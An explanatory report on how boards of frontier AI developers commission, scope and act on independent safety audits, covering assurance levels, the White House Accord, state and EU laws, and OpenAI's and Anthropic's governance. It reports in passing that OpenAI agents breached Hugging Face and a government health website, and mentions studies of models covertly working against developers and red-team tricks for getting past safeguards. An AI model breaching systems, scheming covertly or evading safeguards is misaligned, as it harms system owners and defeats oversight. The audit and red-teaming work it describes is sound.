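# How boards of frontier AI developers govern independent safety audits

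## What is an independent safety audit, and what does a board have to do with it?

In an independent safety audit, outsiders use non-public information to judge whether a frontier AI developer's statements about safety are true and whether its practices meet a stated standard. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Directors already know the idea of an audit from accounting, where external auditors examine a company's financial statements every year and give an opinion on them. *What boards should demand from AI* (Legara, 2026) argues that boards should apply the same discipline to AI.

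Independent safety audits are new in AI, and most outside checks so far have tested single models rather than companies. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for audits (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*). Eight months later, six companies pledged in the voluntary White House Accord to bring in external auditors and have an independent board committee oversee the reports.

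### Board, management and committee

A company's board of directors, usually elected by shareholders, appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. It meets a handful of times a year and depends on other people for nearly everything it knows. Between meetings, management, meaning the chief executive and the other officers, runs the company. It hires staff, sets launch dates and divides up the computing budget. The chief executive often sits on the board too, and so helps oversee the management he or she leads.

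Boards usually address that overlap by appointing independent directors, who have no job in the company and no tie to it, such as a supply contract or a family link to the chief executive, that could sway their judgement. Boards hand detailed subjects to committees of a few directors, who have time to read the papers and then report to the full board. The best-known is the audit committee, which deals with the accounts. Safety can be handled the same way, by a safety committee, though companies may call it something else.

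In an early example from September 2024, OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee, led by Zico Kolter, into a board committee that could delay the launch of a model. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator forms an “independent” safety board* questions the committee's independence because its members also sat on the full board. That is true of every board committee, and a committee can be independent of management without being independent of the company. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) call for independence from the company. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to review its decisions about content. They want overseers who can bind the company, whose funding it cannot claw back, and who control their own membership. A board committee can have the power to bind the company, but it normally doesn't control its own membership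 because the full board picks its members.

Some developers, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. When deciding on a release, they can therefore weigh public safety directly, without first showing that caution will benefit shareholders, though they must judge how much weight to give it.

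The case for involving the board is that management has a conflict of interest. The officers who want a model released on time are often the same people who would have to admit that a safeguard does not work. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* says the principle behind outside testing is that management should not be the only judge of its own controls.

### What sets an audit apart

In a frontier AI audit, as AVERI defines it, outsiders verify the developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep and secure access to non-public information. Several other kinds of check share part of this description. They are easiest to tell apart with a single example, in which a developer has finished training a model and states that it gives no meaningful help to anyone trying to make a biological weapon.

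An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, biologists might ask the model several hundred laboratory questions and score the answers. The developer's staff or an outside firm can run such a test. The score still needs interpreting. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, cautions that a test of biological knowledge may measure general scientific knowledge rather than dangerous ability.

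In a red-team exercise, testers try to get past a model's safeguards. A tester might pose as a vaccine researcher, or split a forbidden request into ten harmless-looking ones, to get information the model should withhold. A successful attack proves that the safeguards have a flaw, but a failed one is only weak evidence that they work, since the next attacker may have more skill or patience.

A compliance review checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Most large developers publish such a framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will add once a model has them. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* covers reviews carried out by an outside party. For the imagined model, the reviewer would check that the biology tests took place before the release date and that any safeguards they triggered were running.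 A developer with a lax framework could pass easily.

Internal audit is done by a team inside the company that is separate from the people it checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) traces the discipline to the 1930s and describes the standard arrangement, in which a chief audit executive proposes a plan of work, the board approves it, and the team reports to the board. Such a team might check who in the company can access the model before release, and whether an employee's misuse of it would show up in the logs. Its members know the company better than an external auditor could, but because the company employs them, AVERI does not consider their work alone independent enough to convince outsiders.

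Governments test models through public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their staff might ask a model weapons questions that draw on classified knowledge, which developers may lack. Both bodies have found faults that developers fixed before release. These tests cover only the model, though, so a board learns little from them about how its own company makes decisions.

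An auditor would use all these results as evidence when checking the developer's statement. The auditor would also check whether the model the biologists tested is the one customers now use, whether the company keeps a version without safeguards for its own researchers, and whether a thief could copy the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run the model without safeguards. An auditor who is right about the public product can still be badly wrong about the company, so AVERI wants audits to cover the whole developer, including its computing hardware, its security and how it decides what to release.

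### Four levels of assurance

Legara distinguishes the audit, which is the examination, from assurance, the formal opinion that results from it and that other people rely on. How far they can rely on that opinion depends on how thorough the audit was. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026), AVERI's launch paper contains a scale for this, called the AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

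| Level | Time | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents; some key staff | Most of what the company says | No glaring fault turned up in this system |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of training logs; records of release decisions; staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company's tests hold up, and it followed its own release procedure in the cases examined |
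| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights; safety-related communications; major decisions as they happen | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The safety claims are very probably true, and no large training run has stayed hidden |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Very little: chiefly that no wholly unknown method of evasion exists | The claims hold even if the company tried to cheat |

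The level indicates the degree of confidence in a finding, favorable or not. An auditor working at AAL-3 could report with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are poor.

The difference between AAL-2 and AAL-3 matters most to a director. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and carelessness, and those at AAL-2 can also catch selective reporting of favorable test results, but neither are likely to catch deliberate concealment. If a manager hid a failed biology test, an AAL-2 auditor would find it only if the sample happened to include it.

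AAL-1 is the minimum AVERI recommends now for frontier AI, and AAL-2 is its near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 it considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. It gave tentative dates of early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, provided serious investment began soon. AAL-1 is a modest minimum. Fortune likened it to the outside evaluations developers already use, and some other professions would not call work of that depth an audit. The scale is also a first sketch by an institute that exists to promote audits, so a board that reads "AAL-2" on a report still needs to ask what the auditor saw.

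### Six decisions in the life of one audit

Suppose a safety committee oversees an audit of the imagined model. The committee has to decide whether to commission the audit, whom to hire, what scope and access to grant, who receives the report, what to do about the findings, and what to publish. Management could make all of these decisions without the board, but each one it made alone would make the audit less valuable.

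A board that commissions safety audits can decide in advance when they will happen. If it doesn't, management can put an audit off until somebody outside the company insists. Brundage has said that he saw at OpenAI how companies work out the norms for such checks on their own, The Decoder reported. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors after its agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face and after it signed the White House Accord, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributed the step to political pressure. AVERI suggests a deep review of slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, with further reviews after a major training run, a release or a serious incident.

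Managers who choose their own auditor may be tempted to pick a lenient one. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, recalls that before the crash of 2008 banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade their packages of loans, and went to a more compliant agency when an analyst objected. He is criticizing a proposed market of government-licensed AI verifiers, but the same thing can happen wherever managers pick the firm that will examine them. The problem is worse when the auditor and the company have other business together. Anthropic has hired Accenture as an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with continuing access to its systems and staff, and will pay for the work directly. The two already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and a group of evaluators has argued in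 an open letter against such ties. If independent directors choose the auditor, it no longer owes the job to the managers it examines. The company still pays the fee, however, and AVERI would like the industry to find another way to fund audits.

An audit's scope is the list of systems, risks and claims it covers, and anything left off the list goes unexamined. OpenAI's four agreements, as ITPro describes them, show how specific the list can be. Apollo Research will study whether selected models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.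 These are substantial assignments with unusual access, including to source code and training data, but they cover models and the tools for monitoring them, not how OpenAI decides on a release. If managers draw up the list alone, they can leave out the area that worries them most, or the one where a bad finding would cause the longest delay. A board committee can ask the auditor what is missing and insist that the report state any refusal of access.

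Under AVERI's proposal, the auditor sends its full report to the board and the relevant executives, and in some cases to a regulator. The company may correct factual errors in the draft, but the auditor keeps a record of the changes the company requested. Without a direct line to the auditor, the board may instead receive a summary by the officers whose work the auditor criticised, and directors cannot tell what was left out. Some outside work is written mainly for a developer's staff. The "primary audience" for Goodfire's research, for example, is OpenAI's own researchers. The research may well help them build safer models, but directors cannot treat it as a report to the board.

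An auditor can only recommend, so its findings change nothing until someone inside the company acts on them. If the auditor shows that a patient user can coax weapons advice out of the imagined model, the committee can hold the release until the fault is repaired, allow a release to a small group of customers, or accept the risk and record why. Repair, or remediation, needs a named owner, a deadline and then a second test, because changing the model can invalidate earlier test results. If management handles all this alone, the officer responsible for meeting the launch deadline also decides whether the fault is serious and when it counts as fixed. To prevent that, the committee needs both the report and the power to halt, which is the formal authority to stop or delay a model's training or release.

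The last step is publication, where some secrecy is justified because a full account of how testers got past the safeguards would show attackers how to do the same. AVERI proposes a public summary of the scope, the assurance level and the conclusions, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. Managers who control the text can publish only the reassuring findings and cite security as the reason for withholding the rest. Tom's Guide notes that companies under voluntary schemes keep considerable control over what reaches the public, and that evaluators must be free to explain what they could not check. For the imagined model, a fair summary might state that testers spent three weeks on the public version, found no serious help with biological weapons, and never saw the version that the company's own researchers use.

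## What have developers promised, and what does the law require?

Six companies have promised independent safety audits in the White House Accord, a one-page agreement without legal force. Illinois requires yearly audits, but only from 2028. Most other laws on frontier AI require developers to publish information about their safety work but let them decide whether an outsider checks it.

### The four layers of the Accord

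President Trump signed the Accord on 29 September 2026 with six executives: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). Microsoft and Amazon, which also train large models, are not among the signatories. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the main terms, under which each company commits to four layers of "controls and audits":

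1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the danger that models hack into technical systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
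4. An independent committee of the board oversees the people who run the controls, receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The term most useful to directors sends the auditors' reports to the committee. The promise of outside scrutiny is weaker than it first appears, because the Accord accepts an "evaluator". A firm that only tests models might satisfy it without looking at how the company decides on a release. The phrase "operating as intended" also lets the company set the standard it is judged by. If a developer designs a filter to catch six in ten dangerous questions about biology, and it does, an auditor could truthfully report that the filter operates as intended.

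The committee has to ensure repairs happen, but the Accord does not give it the power to halt a release in the meantime. The signatories are managers, and a chief executive can't create a board committee alone, so each board still has to set one up or give the work to an existing committee.

### What the Accord leaves undefined

According to the National Law Review, the Accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence, no testing method and no duty to publish results. The government will not necessarily choose or approve the auditors. The Accord also does not specify how the board committee should operate or what it must do when an auditor reports a serious problem.

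A company that breaks its pledge faces no penalty under the Accord, and no federal agency supervises compliance. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interprets the agreement as a sign that the United States will stick to self-regulation. Other laws might still apply. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which could include a developer that advertised an audit it never commissioned. Shareholders might also cite a broken pledge in a lawsuit over directors' oversight duty under Delaware law. Both possibilities are speculative, and neither process would be quick.

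Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the missing definitions a critical gap. She argues that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigor, and businesses and regulators would not know how far to trust either. In one of her examples, a firm agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favorable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The firm's objectivity is also in doubt if it helped design the controls. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, open methods, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins and an independent check on the quality of assessors' work. She also thinks the job takes both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers might exploit them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance and evidence.

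Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that sells accredited AI assurance, as a note above her article discloses. Strict accreditation rules would probably bring firms like hers business and could exclude research groups like METR, whose strength is testing frontier models. But her worry about conflicts of interest is sound, as Accenture's existing business ties to Anthropic show.

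There is a reasonable case for leaving the terms open. Developers know things about their systems that regulators don't, the National Law Review points out, and a rule that prescribed every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete. A general requirement for effective controls and independent testing may stay useful for longer. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) regards the Accord as in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he too sees unanswered questions. Desai herself warns against making assurance too expensive for smaller developers to take part.

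The argument about obsolescence is strong for test methods, since biology questions that were difficult for last year's models may reveal little about next year's. It is much weaker for independence, because an auditor who helped build the controls has a conflict of interest whatever the technology. A board could therefore write its own rules on conflicts now and review the test methods before each audit.

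### The milestones of December 2026

Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December 2026 and agreed dates with them. CNA (2026) reported the dates from a White House statement, which lists SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI.

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
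| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

The wording is softest on the board's role. The companies agreed to hire an auditor but only "aim" to have the committee meet. A company can meet every deadline and still hire its auditor a month before its committee meets, which in practice leaves the choice to managers. It can also hire the auditor before settling the minimum standards for the controls the auditor will examine. A board can avoid both problems by convening its committee in December to approve the appointment and by leaving room in the contract to revise the scope once the standards exist.

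The milestones do not include a finished audit. Even an audit at the lightest level on AVERI's scale takes a few weeks to a few months, so a company that hires its auditor on December 31 is unlikely to have findings for a committee that meets in January.

CNA's report names no company that has met the milestones. Some companies have parts of the structure in place. OpenAI has a board safety committee and agreements with four outside assessors, and Anthropic has hired Accenture. Without a definition of an auditor, it is hard to judge whether those contracts would count. METR's work for OpenAI comes close to what the Accord describes because it includes an assessment of monitoring, but it covers one large training run, not the company's controls as a whole.

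### Which laws require an audit

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) distinguishes transparency from verification. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and parts of the EU AI Act generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Illinois's SB 315 adds verification by an outside party. The table also covers the EU's voluntary code of practice and a proposal from Australia, neither of which is binding law.

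| Rule | Does it require an audit? | Who is covered? | From when? | Does it name the board? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year, by an independent third party | Large frontier developers | Law: 1 January 2027. Audits: 1 January 2028 | No board role in the published summary of the audit rules |
| California SB 53 | No. Developers disclose how they use outside assessors | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | Only as a recipient of employees' safety reports |
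| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Reportedly, but the duty on developers is unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | It prescribes no board committee |
| EU AI Act | No. Developers test their own models, and the European Commission can appoint experts | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Duties: August 2025. Enforcement: August 2026 | No |
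| EU code of practice (voluntary) | No full audit, but outside evaluation of models, with exceptions | Companies that sign | August 2025 | Yes, or another independent body |
| Australia (proposal) | Companies would have to allow independent evaluation | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia | No date | Not in the announcement |

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The act closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's and New York's laws, according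 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois audit as a check on the developer's compliance, which is narrower than the audit AVERI envisions. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the act requires each large developer to write and publish its own safety framework, covering subjects such as catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's internal use of its models. The developer still decides much of what the framework contains, so a board that wants to know whether the developer's promises are adequate would have to include that question in the audit's scope.

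LegiScan's summary mentions rules on the auditor's access and on how results are reported, retained and published, but no role for directors. A safety committee can secure a role if the auditor's contract names it as a recipient of the full report. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the act also creates confidential channels for employees who raise safety concerns. An auditor might ask to see the concerns raised through them.

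California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the law does not require them to hire any. Under the whistleblower provisions, they must run an anonymous channel for safety concerns and normally have to share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors every quarter.

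As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers who volunteered, and AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors. By November 2026, Olayinka James, the founder of an AI assurance company, was describing the two measures as "mandating independent AI auditors and a state registry", according to Nairametrics' *Global enterprise AI Firm, AURÄI, Launches to Monitor, Govern, and Certify AI* (2026). He was launching a product at the time, and his description leaves out which companies need an audit and from when. A register alone determines only who may work as an auditor. A board should have its lawyers read the final texts before it treats either measure as a duty to commission an audit.

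New York's amended RAISE Act has much the same core requirements as California's SB 53, and Morrison Foerster confirms that neither law requires the annual audit that Illinois does. A developer that prepares for Illinois will probably have most of the documents it needs for the other two states, but one that prepares only for California or New York would still need an auditor for Illinois.

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations falls into this category. Providers must test these models, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. They don't have to hire an auditor, but the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, even without the board's agreement.

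The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks unless, for instance, a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a suitable evaluator without success. The code assigns oversight of these risks to the "management body in its supervisory function", which in an American company is roughly the board, or to another independent body. That body also receives assurance that the company's risk management is adequate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. The companies that signed the safety chapter had therefore accepted a form of independent oversight a year before the Accord.

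**Australia.** After OpenAI agents infiltrated a government health website, the Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate for mandatory protections. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that frontier AI companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and that a new regulator could impose "significant penalties". There is no draft bill yet, nor any threshold for deciding which companies the law would cover.

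### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The developers may end up writing the qualifications for auditors themselves. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an organization, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms.

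The rest comes mainly from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) repeated the main points without independently verifying them. The companies had not announced a launch by early December.

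A Chinese-language account of the report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), gives the most detail about the body's work. The body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and set up a system for certifying audit firms and individual auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does. Membership was also undecided. The planners did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, though the standards might apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

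Certification would answer Desai's question about who is qualified. The reports do not explain whether it would also cover conflicts of interest, such as an auditor's other contracts with the developer, or whether auditors would have to publish anything. Stan adds that nobody has set out the authority's enforcement powers. FINRA is a poor guide because federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A developer could presumably ignore or leave a private authority.

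The three companies originally wanted federal involvement. According to 李, the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang opposed it, and officials told the three to agree on standards among themselves first. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, also reported that Zuckerberg had advised Trump against the idea. Zuckerberg and Huang later signed the Accord, which commits all six companies to meet regularly and work out safety standards. Meta and Nvidia therefore have another forum for standards, and might not accept an auditor's certificate from a body their rivals founded.

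The Straits Times reported that the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere had accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gadinis (2026) defends the general approach in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, arguing that AI companies need independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator under White House control. Much depends on how independent the authority will be. If three developers pay for the body that certifies their auditors, they could influence all the available auditors at once, whereas a manager who picks a lenient firm affects only one audit. The choice of staff raises a similar problem, because 李 lists Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, among the possible scientific advisers, and METR is one of the firms now assessing OpenAI. The working group had not yet contacted some of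 the people on that list.

Companies that follow the Accord's timetable will probably choose their auditors before the authority has certified anyone. A board can allow for that by hiring its first auditor for one year and reconsidering the choice once the authority or a legislature has published qualifications.

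## Who in each company can order an audit or stop a release?

At OpenAI, a committee of the controlling nonprofit has explicit power to halt a release. Anthropic does not appear to have an equally explicit rule, but an independent trust picks most of its directors, and a majority of the board could presumably vote to stop a release. At both companies, the right to order an audit is harder to find, and a director has to infer it partly from other powers.

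### OpenAI's committee and its power to halt

If an auditor finds a serious fault in a new OpenAI model a week before launch, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risk and recommends safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published safety framework. Sam Altman, the chief executive, or his delegate then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The group only advises, and its members work for the company Altman runs.

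OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The committee sits within the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the commercial company. It could already delay launches, and OpenAI broadened that power in an October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, which set the conditions under which he would not object to the company's restructuring.

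That last provision lets the committee act if an auditor concludes that the thresholds themselves are too lax, without first showing that management broke a rule. OpenAI also made this commitment to a state official, so the power would presumably be harder to withdraw than a rule in its own framework.

The committee's explicit power to halt covers releases, but a model can also do damage while the company is still training or testing it. To stop a dangerous training run, the committee would have to rely on its more general authority over safety procedures. A careful committee would settle with management in advance whether that authority extends to training.

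If the commercial company ignored the committee, the Foundation could replace the company's entire board, because the Foundation appoints and removes every director. The new directors could then dismiss the chief executive. This remedy is powerful but slow, and many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so they would in effect be removing themselves, or at least overruling a decision they had taken part in.

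Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the arrangement stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out charitable grants. But she worries about the overlap between the boards, since "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." The Foundation's 26% stake in the business adds to the problem, because delaying a launch can reduce the value of the Foundation's assets even if none of its directors stands to gain personally.

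Two people are partial exceptions to the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer. This means neither man has to oversee a launch he voted for as a director of the company. Christiano also knows the rival model of oversight because he was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's trust.

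The committee's authority over safety procedures is probably broad enough to let it require an independent audit. Requiring an audit gives it less control than commissioning one, because management could still choose the firm, negotiate the scope and see the draft first. The committee could address this by writing into the procedure that it must approve the auditor. The auditor's contract should also name the committee as a recipient of the report, because the Accord promises reports to "an independent board committee" and OpenAI has two boards, so the phrase could refer to a committee of either one.

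### Anthropic's trust and the directors it picks

Anthropic, which listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, divides control between its founders and an independent trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust's single Class T share generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust fills four of the board's seven seats.

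The trust supplements Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. The directors of such a company still answer to its stockholders, who alone can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) gives this as the reason for creating a new kind of stockholder with no financial interest in the business. Anthropic's outside lawyers described the combination of the trust and public benefit status as the company's main innovation in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

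Anthropic's trustees choose directors and give advice, but they do not manage the company or set its strategy, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus. They also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. An Anthropic spokesperson said the same in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in 2023, adding that the trust could not remove any other employee.

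To stop a release that management wanted, the trust would therefore have to work through the board. It could try to persuade the directors it had picked and, if they refused, replace them. The new directors could then vote to hold the model back or to dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. This could take weeks, by which time the model might already have been released.

Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected the board to make the important decisions and the trust to deal with long-range issues, such as whether the company's leaders have reason to test future models carefully. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board on releases. The directors of a Delaware corporation can generally overrule its managers, so the board probably already has the power to stop a release, but it may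 lack a procedure that brings the decision to the directors in time. A board could fix that with a resolution requiring management to submit certain releases for approval, such as any model that an auditor has criticized.

The trust does receive advance notice of some actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples from the company's charter before the listing: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Such notice lets the trustees alert their directors. Neither example covers an ordinary product launch, which is the decision an auditor's findings are most likely to affect.

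### A majority with an empty seat

The trust's control of the board has also depended on keeping its seats filled. When the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, Anthropic announced that the trust's directors had become a majority. Jay Kreps, another director chosen by the trust, resigned in May 2026. loops found that his seat was still empty on 7 October, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, Anthropic's chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

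All three of the trust's directors could therefore have voted to delay a launch and lost. The trust could have restored its majority by appointing another director. A board that relies on independent directors to stop a release should treat a vacancy among them as urgent and know who breaks a tie.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report that KSL carried. The trust chose Narasimhan and presumably Liddell too, as loops infers by elimination. If so, the trust can remove both from the board, and the founders can't vote them out in an ordinary election.

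Narasimhan has overseen the development of more than 35 medicines in an industry where companies need a regulator's approval before they can sell a product. That experience is useful for judging a safety case. But he also runs a large company, and the committee has only two members. If one is ill or has a conflict of interest, the other has to judge the auditor's findings alone.

The nominating and corporate governance committee is less independent. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations but exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has most of the votes for directors. KSL reported that Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on this committee. In many companies, this committee also recommends who sits on the other committees. If Anthropic's does so, a senior officer has a say in who receives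 audits of the company she helps run, though the trust still decides who fills its four seats.

### Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, gives the trust a more direct role in external reviews. The trust can request an external review of a risk report, the company's assessment of the dangers its models pose, and it approves the reviewer. It also receives regular safety briefings. The policy no longer contains Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, so an unfavorable review would not by itself stop development or a release.

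This is the clearest public example, at either company, of people outside management having a say in who checks the company's work. A chief executive who wanted a lenient reviewer would need the trustees' agreement. But the right is narrower than a right to commission a full audit, because a reviewer of a risk report starts from what the company has written and can confirm it only with access to the tests and records behind it. The trust's approval may not extend to other outside work, such as Accenture's contract as an embedded assessor.

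The trustees' expertise affects how well they can use the right. Four of the five seats are filled (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

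A former central banker can recognize a reviewer's conflict of interest as well as anyone, but it takes technical knowledge to tell whether a firm can find a model's hidden faults. The trustees could fill the vacant seat with someone who has that knowledge, or take advice from someone with no stake in which firm is chosen.

### What the founders' vote controls

Anthropic's seven co-founders own the only share of Class F stock through a company called Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Investors who buy the ordinary Class A shares divide the other 49.9%, however many shares they own in total.

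Each founder has one vote within Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and a majority normally decides how the LLC uses its share. Any four of the seven can therefore control the 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. Dario Amodei can't do so alone. Four founders could, for example, defeat a pension fund's proposal at the annual meeting that Anthropic commission an independent audit every year, even if every other shareholder supported it.

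If the founders cannot reach a majority, their votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A shareholders' votes, provided enough Class A shareholders vote. If 70% of Class A votes favored the audit, 70% of the founders' votes would too. A split among the founders would therefore leave the decision to the public investors.

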